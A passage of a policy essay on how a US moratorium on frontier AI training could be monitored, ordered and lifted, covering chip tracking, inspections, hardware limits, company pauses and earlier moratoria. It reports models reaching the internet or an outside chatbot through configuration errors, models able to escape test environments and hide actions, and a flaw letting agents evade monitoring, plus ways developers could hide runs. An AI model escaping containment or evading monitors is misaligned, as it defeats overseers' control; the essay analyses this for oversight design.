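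| Computing logs | How many operations a run used | Runs that nobody logged | Research |
| Mechanisms in chips | Where a chip is, or how much it has computed | Older chips; tampering | Location tracking exists; computing limits are prototypes or concepts |
| Whistleblowers | What a company is doing, and why | Secrets that very few people know | People can report now; rewards and stronger protection are proposed for chip smuggling |

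### Tracking the chips

A register would track each chip from the factory onward. The maker would give the chip an identifier and report who bought it, and later owners would report every resale or move. Officials could then compare the number of chips registered to each company with the number they find in its data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a worldwide register of this kind as part of a "pause button" for AI training. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those companies have already bought, because so few factories make advanced AI chips.

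Even large purchases can escape the records. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At roughly $30,000 per chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, enough for a three-month run at the example cap. Smuggled exports are mainly a problem for an international agreement, but a domestic register would face the same kind of fraud.

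The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would come closest to creating a register. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips within a year. This could be a periodic on-site audit, a regular statement from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, or an electronic location check. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to.

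Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach the act to the final defence package with few changes. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The package also includes tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, which would help keep production in a few places where officials can watch it.

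The June text of the act expressly excludes chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. The Business Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both support the act, but the government would get no information from it about their American data centres. Congress would have to extend the record to domestic chips before anyone could use it to enforce an American training limit.

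The electronic location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed of light × t ÷ 2.

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer that contacted it. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise, but someone cheating can only delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away. The method is good enough to show that a chip isn't in China, provided nobody has stolen the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

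The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. Nvidia has since settled much of the dispute by requiring companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits.

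Other objections are harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate sensitive American chips or disable them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the audits would be periodic, so a company expecting one could move the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent the same kind of concealment.

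### Asking data centres and cloud companies

Owners of large data centres know who uses their chips, and a law can make them report it. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on large data centres as well as training runs. A president might be able to restore that requirement under the Defense Production Act, if the Act's power to collect information is still in force.

The newest federal reporting rule covers data centres abroad. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit equals the top speed of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA,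 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), and linked data centres count as one (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

To use this rule, suppliers must find out who owns the data centre and who its customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a centre refuses to provide this information, the government will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. American companies receiving chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, don't need a licence but must report every month. The rule doesn't require them to report on their chips in the United States.

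A moratorium could borrow much of this. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a reporting duty at that size would cover clusters far too small to break the cap. Counting linked sites together also makes sense. But the export rule is mainly about the customer's identity, and a developer could pass every identity check while using the chips to train an illegal model.

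Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore make cloud companies record the purpose of each large computing job, log its chip use and report anything suspicious, much as banks must report possible money laundering. Banks sometimes break those rules, and TD Bank paid a $1.3 billion penalty in 2024 for doing so. Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres, so nobody outside the company would be checking their computing jobs.

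Congress would need to write the reporting power into the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, given the agency's earlier advice on remote access. A developer accused of an illegal run would surely argue in court that the government had exceeded its authority.

### Electricity and satellite images

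A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much power. A 2023-era chip draws about 700 watts, or perhaps twice that including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The 32,000 chips would need about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Belfield describes a possible run in 2030 that would need five gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people.

Officials could compare a data centre's reported computing with its electricity use, and check satellite images for construction, cooling equipment and new power lines. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Barnett suggests using satellite and power evidence mainly for places such as military sites, where a government won't let foreign inspectors in.

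These methods would work best against someone who secretly built a large new data centre. They would be much weaker against an existing frontier developer, which could use part of a known data centre. The building would look the same from above, and its electricity use might hardly change if the developer moved chips from customer work to training.

### Inspections and computing logs

Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and make sure nobody had altered the equipment. These inspections needn't resemble the Prohibition-style raids that Brookings ruled out. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, but that they don't need evidence of a crime at that site to get one. A moratorium law could use the same procedure. Barnett suggests stationing inspectors on site continuously, as the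 Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

An inspector could start checking what the chips compute by accounting for how the developer used its chip-days. A developer with 200,000 chips has 18 million chip-days available in 90 days. A run at the example cap takes 2.9 million of them, or 16 per cent, so the company would have to make up a lot of other work to hide it. With a million chips, the same run would take only about 3 per cent, so a forbidden run of a fixed size becomes easier to hide as companies buy more chips.

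An auditor could randomly test chips that a company says are idle. In a method Belfield describes, the auditor sends a chip a calculation, and a late answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. The auditor doesn't learn what that work is. If a developer secretly used 5 per cent of its supposedly idle chips, the chance that n random tests would all miss them would be 0.95^n, which is about 5 per cent for 60 tests and less than 1 per cent for 100. These tests take few resources, but they are useless for chips that are openly serving customers, since those are busy anyway.

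The researcher Yonadav Shavit, who proposed the method in 2023, also suggested a way to check declared training. The developer would keep the training data and save copies of the model at intervals during the run. An inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating a thousandth of a run at the cap would take 400 chips about a week. This would give the inspector good evidence of how the developer trained that model, but no evidence about undeclared runs.

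To find undeclared runs, monitors must distinguish training from ordinary use. Barnett points out that a finished frontier model can run on a few chips, so constant heavy traffic among thousands of chips is a useful warning sign. Reinforcement learning makes this sign less reliable, because the model's attempts at tasks can take most of the computation and look much like answering customers' requests. If no one can make reliable monitors, Barnett's fallback is to show inspectors everything the chips run, or to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though few companies would accept either for long.

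### Limits built into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers and one from the campaign group PauseAI, want to make forbidden training physically difficult. They combine chip registers and customer checks with limits on chip production, export controls and controls inside the hardware. For each mechanism, they describe who would set the rule, how it would take effect and how an outsider could verify compliance. They rate only the hardware controls, judging them on resistance to tampering, ease and the research still needed.

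| Hardware control | How it would take effect | How officials would verify it | Resistance to tampering | Research still needed, as estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on operations | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Signed records of what the chip computed | High | Several years |
| Offline licence | The chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence | Control over renewals | Low if done in firmware | Less than a year |
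| Limit on networking | Only a fixed group of chips can exchange data quickly | Cable inspections, cameras and connection records | Medium | Less than a year |
| Model locking | The weights stay encrypted until an overseer supplies a key | Audits, and a watch for unapproved releases | High with secure hardware | One to five years |

The strongest version of a cap would put each chip in a sealed box with a small supervising processor, though nobody can buy such a box yet. The processor would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and pass that record along with the result. Adding up the records, back to the random initial weights, would give the total computation used to train the finished model. Unlike a simple counter on each chip, this method would work even if the developer divided the run among many chips.

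An offline licence is much closer to being practical, because chipmakers could add it to existing chips through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. If each licence allowed 10^21 operations, a 2023-era chip running continuously would need a new one about every 29 days. The regulator could stop a run by refusing to renew it. But a chip would use up its licence whether it was serving a hospital or training a forbidden model, so somebody would still have to find out what it was doing. A determined company might also alter the firmware or forge a licence.

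Al Ramiah and colleagues have the most doubts about limiting how quickly chips can exchange data. Large training runs used to need extremely fast connections, but in January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported similar results with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Developers could also split a run into smaller jobs that each obeyed the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that networking limits are worth having only alongside a way to track total computation.

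Model locking would keep a developer from releasing a model without permission, but the developer could still train the model and use it internally, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

According to Barnett, chip monitoring was still limited to prototypes and demonstrations in 2026. He wants it to withstand attacks by a hostile state, but a domestic moratorium could start with something weaker, since an American company that opened a sealed box would risk prosecution. The Chip Security Act would do little to bring these controls closer, because its June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to chips for location checks.

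### Why whistleblowers matter

A whistleblower can provide information that meters and satellites can't, such as which job is illegal and who approved it. Brookings treated the need for a whistleblower as a weakness, but a frontier company has many employees who could come forward. More than a thousand AI company employees signed the July statement asking for a way to slow development. A manager planning an illegal run would have to assume that some of the people working on it shared that view.

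Even nuclear inspectors depend on tips. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced a secret enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors established the details afterward, although Al Ramiah and colleagues credit international monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s.

The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. It would also protect them from dismissal, promise them confidentiality and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House has not yet voted on it. The bill doesn't cover illegal training, but a moratorium could copy it. If the fine were $10 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, a run discovered after 30 days could earn the informant $30 million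 to $90 million. That might persuade even an engineer with valuable shares in the company to report it.

But sixty days would be too long to wait when the run might take ninety. Employees also need a definition clear enough for them to recognise a violation, and enough information to see one. A company could divide the work so that few people understood the whole run. If AI systems take over more of the research, there may be fewer people to notice anything wrong.

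### Small clusters and training across many sites

All these methods work best while dangerous training needs a few large clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that four trends are eroding that advantage and, more broadly, governments' ability to restrain AI.

AI chips are spreading, legally and through smuggling. Most are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Researchers at leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train a model across separate sites. Companies are racing to automate AI research, which could soon make rules for human researchers ineffective. Developers are also building more capable models, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted a model's weights.

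Barnett mostly collects other people's evidence and doesn't measure how quickly the window is closing. The evidence on chips is fairly strong because it includes data on their locations and investigations of smuggling. The evidence on distributed training shows that the methods are improving, but not that anyone has used them to evade a government. The paper relies more on forecasts, surveys and AI companies' accounts of their own progress for automated research and dangerous models. Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should prepare early.

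The paper lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder. Barnett classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and better algorithms, since a government can't make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including distributed training and the spread of untracked chips. A government can repair other problems, such as a flaw in its chip monitors.

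Distributed training and better algorithms together make detection especially hard. If every site with more than 750 chips had to report, a developer avoiding this rule would need 43 sites to assemble 32,000 chips. Suppose each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, perhaps by a supplier or a power company. The chance of at least one being noticed would be 89 per cent. But if training became three times more efficient each year, a model of the same ability would take only about 3,600 chips to train after two years. The developer would then need five sites, and the chance of detection would fall to 23 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but the chance of detection would fall in a similar way with any figure close to it.

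The government could respond by requiring owners of smaller clusters to report them. Barnett also suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites, and giving the search to intelligence agencies. A skilled group might fool the internet providers, and each reduction in the reporting threshold would require more universities and ordinary businesses to report. Keeping chips from scattering would be less intrusive. Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead.

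Training runs split across secret sites are a more serious threat to a long moratorium than to a short one. Today's frontier companies already have their chips in large data centres and would gain little by moving them to dozens of secret sites for six months. After algorithms have improved for several years, the likely violator might be a much smaller group that officials had never heard of.

### The people an agency would need

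Brookings wrote in 2023 that the government had neither the people nor the technical means to verify compliance, and this is still Brookings's strongest objection. An agency would need staff to reconcile chip sales with power bills, engineers who had run large clusters, hardware specialists who could spot tampering, and investigators to follow up tips. It would also need its own chips to repeat parts of declared runs. If it watched 50 large data centres and copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of at least two resident inspectors per plant, it would need at least 100 inspectors, plus its other staff. A few hundred specialists might be enough in total. That is small for a federal agency, but they would be hard to recruit because AI companies want the same people.

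The government has many of these skills, but they are spread across agencies. BIS knows the chip trade, and the FBI and the Justice Department investigate smugglers. The intelligence agencies have satellites. The Energy Department's national laboratories run supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, so they employ people who can read a cluster's records. None of them is responsible for checking what American AI companies train.

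BIS would be the obvious candidate, but its recent record is mixed. In the Fable 5 case, it depended on a weakness that outside researchers had found. According to BIS's announcement of the November rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule leaves most of the checking to chip suppliers and data centres.

Building a capable agency would take time. The June version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce 210 days to study ways of tracking exported chips and a year to require them, and tracking a chip is easier than determining what it computes. If Congress imposed a moratorium in an emergency, officials would have to begin with companies' declarations, electricity records and whistleblowers. Those sources might be enough to police a handful of large developers for the first few months.

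## How would a stop be ordered, carried out and lifted?

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Chips break down so often that developers regularly save copies of a model, which let them restart without losing much work. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and carried on from saved copies. A government stop is harder because rivals may gain from it and somebody has to decide when training may resume.

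Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) was an early design for such a stop. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses some work, and other developers are told and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, add safeguards and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme: a voluntary one backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a legal duty to test and pause. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the agreement, since rivals who halt work together can look like a cartel. A government order largely avoids that problem because the companies are obeying the law.

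### The finding and the notices

Suppose evaluators inside a company find, late in a training run, that a model can escape its test environment and hide its actions. They report this to the commerce secretary, who could order a stop under the FRONTIER Act. While the secretary decides, the company may learn of the report, and an unscrupulous manager could copy the model to another data centre. Officials should therefore first order the company to preserve its records and saved copies of the model, which would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

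The stop order should list exactly which runs, copies and uses it covers. Otherwise it may stop more than officials intended, as the June order against Anthropic did. The order also needs a deadline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule that could be a starting point. If a monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

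Commerce would notify the other frontier developers at the same time and order them to stop comparable runs. Congress would have to add this power, because the FRONTIER Act would require a separate finding about each model. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a 90-day order against only one company could erase its whole lead. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers in their own models if only the company that found one had to stop.

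But if everyone has to stop, a rival whose model has passed every test will object to losing months over another company's failure, while a company in third place might welcome the delay. One compromise would be to halt the rivals for perhaps two weeks while evaluators test their models for the same ability, then let the companies whose models pass resume training. Those companies would gain on the one that failed, which would bring back some of the incentive to hide bad results.

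The notice to rivals should describe the dangerous ability well enough for them to check their own models for it, without explaining how the first developer produced it. Officials should publish the order as soon as every company has it, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly and someone could make a lot of money by trading on advance knowledge of a stop.

### What stops and what may continue

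| Activity | During a stop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining above the limit | Stops | The developer relabels the run as several small ones |
| Reinforcement learning on a covered model | Stops | The developer calls it testing |
| Internal use of a new model | Stops, except for supervised tests | The model escapes or helps build its successor |
| Smaller experiments | Continue within a compute allowance | They produce more efficient training methods |
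| Safety research | Continues, with outside checks | It also makes models more capable |
| Service to customers with older models | Continues | The developer collects training data from it |

A stop that covered only pretraining would miss much of the danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws were based on the assumption that more pretraining leads to better models, while companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI treated reinforcement learning on frontier models and the internal use of those models as its highest-risk work, because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks.

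*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a much simpler rule for a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors would have only one thing to check, and companies would keep earning revenue. A customer could still use the model to generate training data and sell it to the developer, so the group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers.

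The rule would also stop any safety research that needs the company's chips. AI Futures Project would like to allow such research but doubts that a regulator could distinguish it from capabilities work, because most research probably involves both. It suggests giving companies a compute allowance for safety research and requiring them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the allowance to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited every competitor. The allowance could start at about 5 per cent of the company's compute, which would do limited harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to 25 per cent if the system worked. But researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods, which most need testing, for fear of giving them away.

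### Why saved copies need protection

A stop leaves a partly trained model behind. If thieves took a copy saved 60 per cent of the way through a run, they would need only the remaining 40 per cent of the computation to finish it, and could do that in a country without a moratorium. Unfinished models may also be easier to misuse. OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so a stolen copy might help with requests that the finished model would refuse.

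Deleting every copy would remove this risk, but it would also destroy evidence, and the developer would lose the model permanently even though the stop was meant to be temporary. It would be better to encrypt the copies and split the key between the developer and the agency, so that neither could open them alone. Evaluators could still study the model under supervision.

A company would need to prepare to protect a half-trained model before any order to stop arrived. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to make the weights harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A less careful developer would probably still have many such issues unfixed if an order came suddenly.

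### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed their own training for safety reasons since July.

| Pause | Duration | What stopped | Stated reason | Cost, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and signs of critical hacking ability in a coming model | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" |
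| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | No figure; heavy use of compute for security tests |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Better protection of weights, and better alignment | "Very substantial" in a close race |

OpenAI halted quickly in July but restarted slowly. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it paused all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then went through the remaining workloads one by one. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads for Astra, the unreleased model with the worrying hacking abilities. Smaller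 training runs and evaluations continued, and safety and alignment work had priority for moving to the new secure environments. The new monitoring adds a lasting demand for computing power, equal to roughly 20 per cent of what is used to run the monitored models.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this sort of pacing across laboratories and countries.

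The second pause began in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and is training its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

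Anthropic's delay is different because no incident caused it. The company has postponed pretraining of its next model until January but is continuing smaller projects. It has transferred dozens of technical employees to security and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that the company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied with our safety and ...". Anthropic hasn't published criteria for being satisfied. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

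A six-week delay now means losing more progress than it used to. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, though they had fallen the week before and the rise may have been unrelated.

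These pauses show that frontier companies can stop their most advanced training for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence about a compulsory stop, because each company chose when to pause, what to pause and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

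### Proof and review by a court

Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI restarted on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23. On October 22, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

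If a government ordered a stop, inspectors would have to confirm that the run had stopped, using computing logs and the other monitoring methods, and check any repairs before a restart. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people for this job, but thezvi writes that they are not getting the full employee-like access the laboratories promised, partly because the laboratories want to protect trade secrets. A law could give evaluators the right to see what they need and punish them for leaking it.

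The developer would probably sue within days. A judge asked to suspend the order would consider how likely the developer is to win, what harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and the public interest. The government could show classified evidence to the judge in private. If the judge suspended the order for one developer but not its rivals, that developer would gain the advantage the simultaneous notices were meant to prevent. Congress could reduce this risk by sending every challenge to the same court and setting a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, for a first ruling.

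Delay could also harm the developer, because the order against it might expire before any court decided whether the order was lawful. American courts can still rule on an expired order if the government could repeat it and each one would be too short to review, but a ruling six months later wouldn't restore the developer's lead. Any developer with a good case would therefore benefit from a fast hearing.

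### How should a moratorium end?

Brookings argued that a six-month moratorium would quickly lead to a dispute over what came next. As the end date approached, some people would want to extend it for another six months or longer, others to lift it completely, and others to change what it prohibited. Companies would find it very hard to plan their hiring, research and products.

People would certainly disagree, but the law can specify in advance who decides and what happens if nobody can agree. The main choice is between three ways to end the stop.

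If a moratorium has a fixed end date, training resumes automatically unless Congress acts. Companies can plan for that date, but they can also wait it out without making anything safer. A renewable term, such as the FRONTIER Act's periods of up to 90 days, forces an official to justify each extension, but it also gives companies a new chance to lobby every three months. A restart condition keeps the ban in place until developers show they have met it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt of this kind, which would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while preserving access to current, safe applications. In a divided government, opponents of a longer ban could let it expire on a fixed date by doing nothing, while opponents of AI could prolong a ban with a restart condition the same way, particularly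 if nobody had defined what counts as safe.

A restart condition therefore has to be something a developer can actually pass or fail. Take the fault that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. Evaluators could plant 300 escape attempts of different kinds in a developer's systems and require its monitors to catch them all. If the monitors really missed 1 per cent of such attempts, the chance of a perfect score would be

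0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent.

A perfect score would be good evidence that the true rate was below 1 per cent, but only for attempts like the planted ones. A clever model might use a method the evaluators hadn't thought of.

AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself. Several independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would use a weighted average. The group's example is a 1 per cent chance per company per month of a disaster that permanently disempowers humanity. It admits that this is "enormously high". Three companies at that limit for a year would together run a risk of about 30 per cent, if their risks were independent. Few people would call the 1 per cent limit safe. The group based it on what it thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. The estimates would also be subjective, so a government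 could use them to punish a company it disliked.

The most practical way to end a stop is probably to set a fixed term and publish tests at the start. Developers that passed could resume at the end of the term. Extending the stop for the others would require a new decision, with reasons, at least a month before the deadline. Companies still couldn't be sure of the outcome, as Brookings argues, but they would know what to work on. Anthropic has not given even that much information about January.

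### Would developers leap ahead afterwards?

Another objection is that a moratorium only stores up progress, because developers would keep buying chips and collecting ideas, then start an enormous run on the day it ended. AI Futures Project expects that even under its strictest rule, companies might generate training data for later use and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Anthropic's delay is a small example. The company is assessing significant algorithmic advances before adding them to its training, and if they pass, the January run will presumably include them.

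Suppose the number of chips a developer can use doubles each year and training efficiency triples. A training run of the same length then becomes six times as powerful each year. If neither trend slowed during a pause of t years, a run after the pause would be roughly 6^t times as powerful as one of the same length before it.

| Length of pause | Increase in effective compute at restart |
|---|---|
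| Two weeks | 1.07 times |
| Six weeks | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 2.4 times |
| Three years | 216 times |

AI abilities would jump only modestly after a short pause. Even after a long one, developers would at worst catch up to where they would have been without it, so the pause would not make dangerous abilities arrive sooner. They would probably fall short, because they couldn't test new methods in large runs and investors might buy fewer chips during the pause. Companies could use their stockpiled chips to serve customers in the meantime.

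The objection is stronger when it concerns how much capabilities could jump after a ban. Without a ban, researchers would see several intermediate models and could learn from each one's failures. After a three-year ban, they might go directly from today's models to far more capable ones, using safety methods that nobody had tried on anything in between.

A gradual restart would deal with much of this. A 216-fold increase is a little under eight doublings, so a rule that allowed one doubling every three months, with tests at each step, would spread it over nearly two years. The agency would have to count efficiency gains as well as chips, so the first limit in raw operations would have to be much lower than the limit before the moratorium. Developers would find that hard to accept after waiting three years.

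AI Futures Project proposes a different way to ease companies back into training. When the full pause ends, companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A developer with a million new chips, for example, could use only 50,000 of them for its next big run, though that is still more than enough for the three-month run at 10^26 operations. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

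## What do earlier moratoria in other fields show?

American scientists and officials have halted risky work before, in genetics, oil drilling, virology and aviation. Those cases help answer some questions an AI moratorium raises, such as how courts treat a blanket ban and how long temporary stops last in practice.

| Stop | Who ordered it | What it covered | Who wrote the technical terms | How long it lasted | How it ended |
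|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody; 11 scientists asked for it | Two types of experiment | The scientists | About 7 months | A conference agreed to resume under strict rules |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council | Experiments needing the two highest levels of containment | National Institutes of Health, with additions from a citizens' board | About 7 months | A city ordinance |
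| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Interior secretary | New deepwater wells | Interior Department and White House | 25 days, then 3 months | A judge suspended the first ban; the secretary lifted its replacement |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | White House | New federal funding for certain virus experiments | Federal officials, with an advisory board | 38 months | A new review process |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration | All flights of the aircraft | The aviation agency, reviewing Boeing's repairs | 20 months | The agency approved the repairs and new pilot training |

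### Recombinant DNA: the scientists stop themselves

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

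By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), the resulting letter in *Science* on 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before doing experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

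The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly anyone had tested the hazards. They recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, set up a committee to study the danger and write guidelines, and that scientists hold an international meeting early the following year.

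Many scientists protested, but all complied. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules.

NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). They also set levels of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

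Congress never made these guidelines law, but NIH could enforce them because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. The guidelines allowed amendments, and within a few years researchers' experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

This is the most encouraging precedent for a voluntary pause, but the pause was easy to keep. It covered a few types of experiment and lasted several months, and few of the people involved had money at stake. The hazard also turned out to be small, so we can't tell from it whether the pause would have contained a large one.

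### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, remained contested after the NIH issued its guidelines. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that on 7 July 1976, after two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Less dangerous experiments could continue.

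The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Many people wanted him to appoint supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) because he expected it to create antagonism. He instead chose laypeople who had never done biological research. He appointed nine according to Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, and seven according to the local news site Cambridge Day. They included a physician, a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons, and a nun who worked as a nurse.

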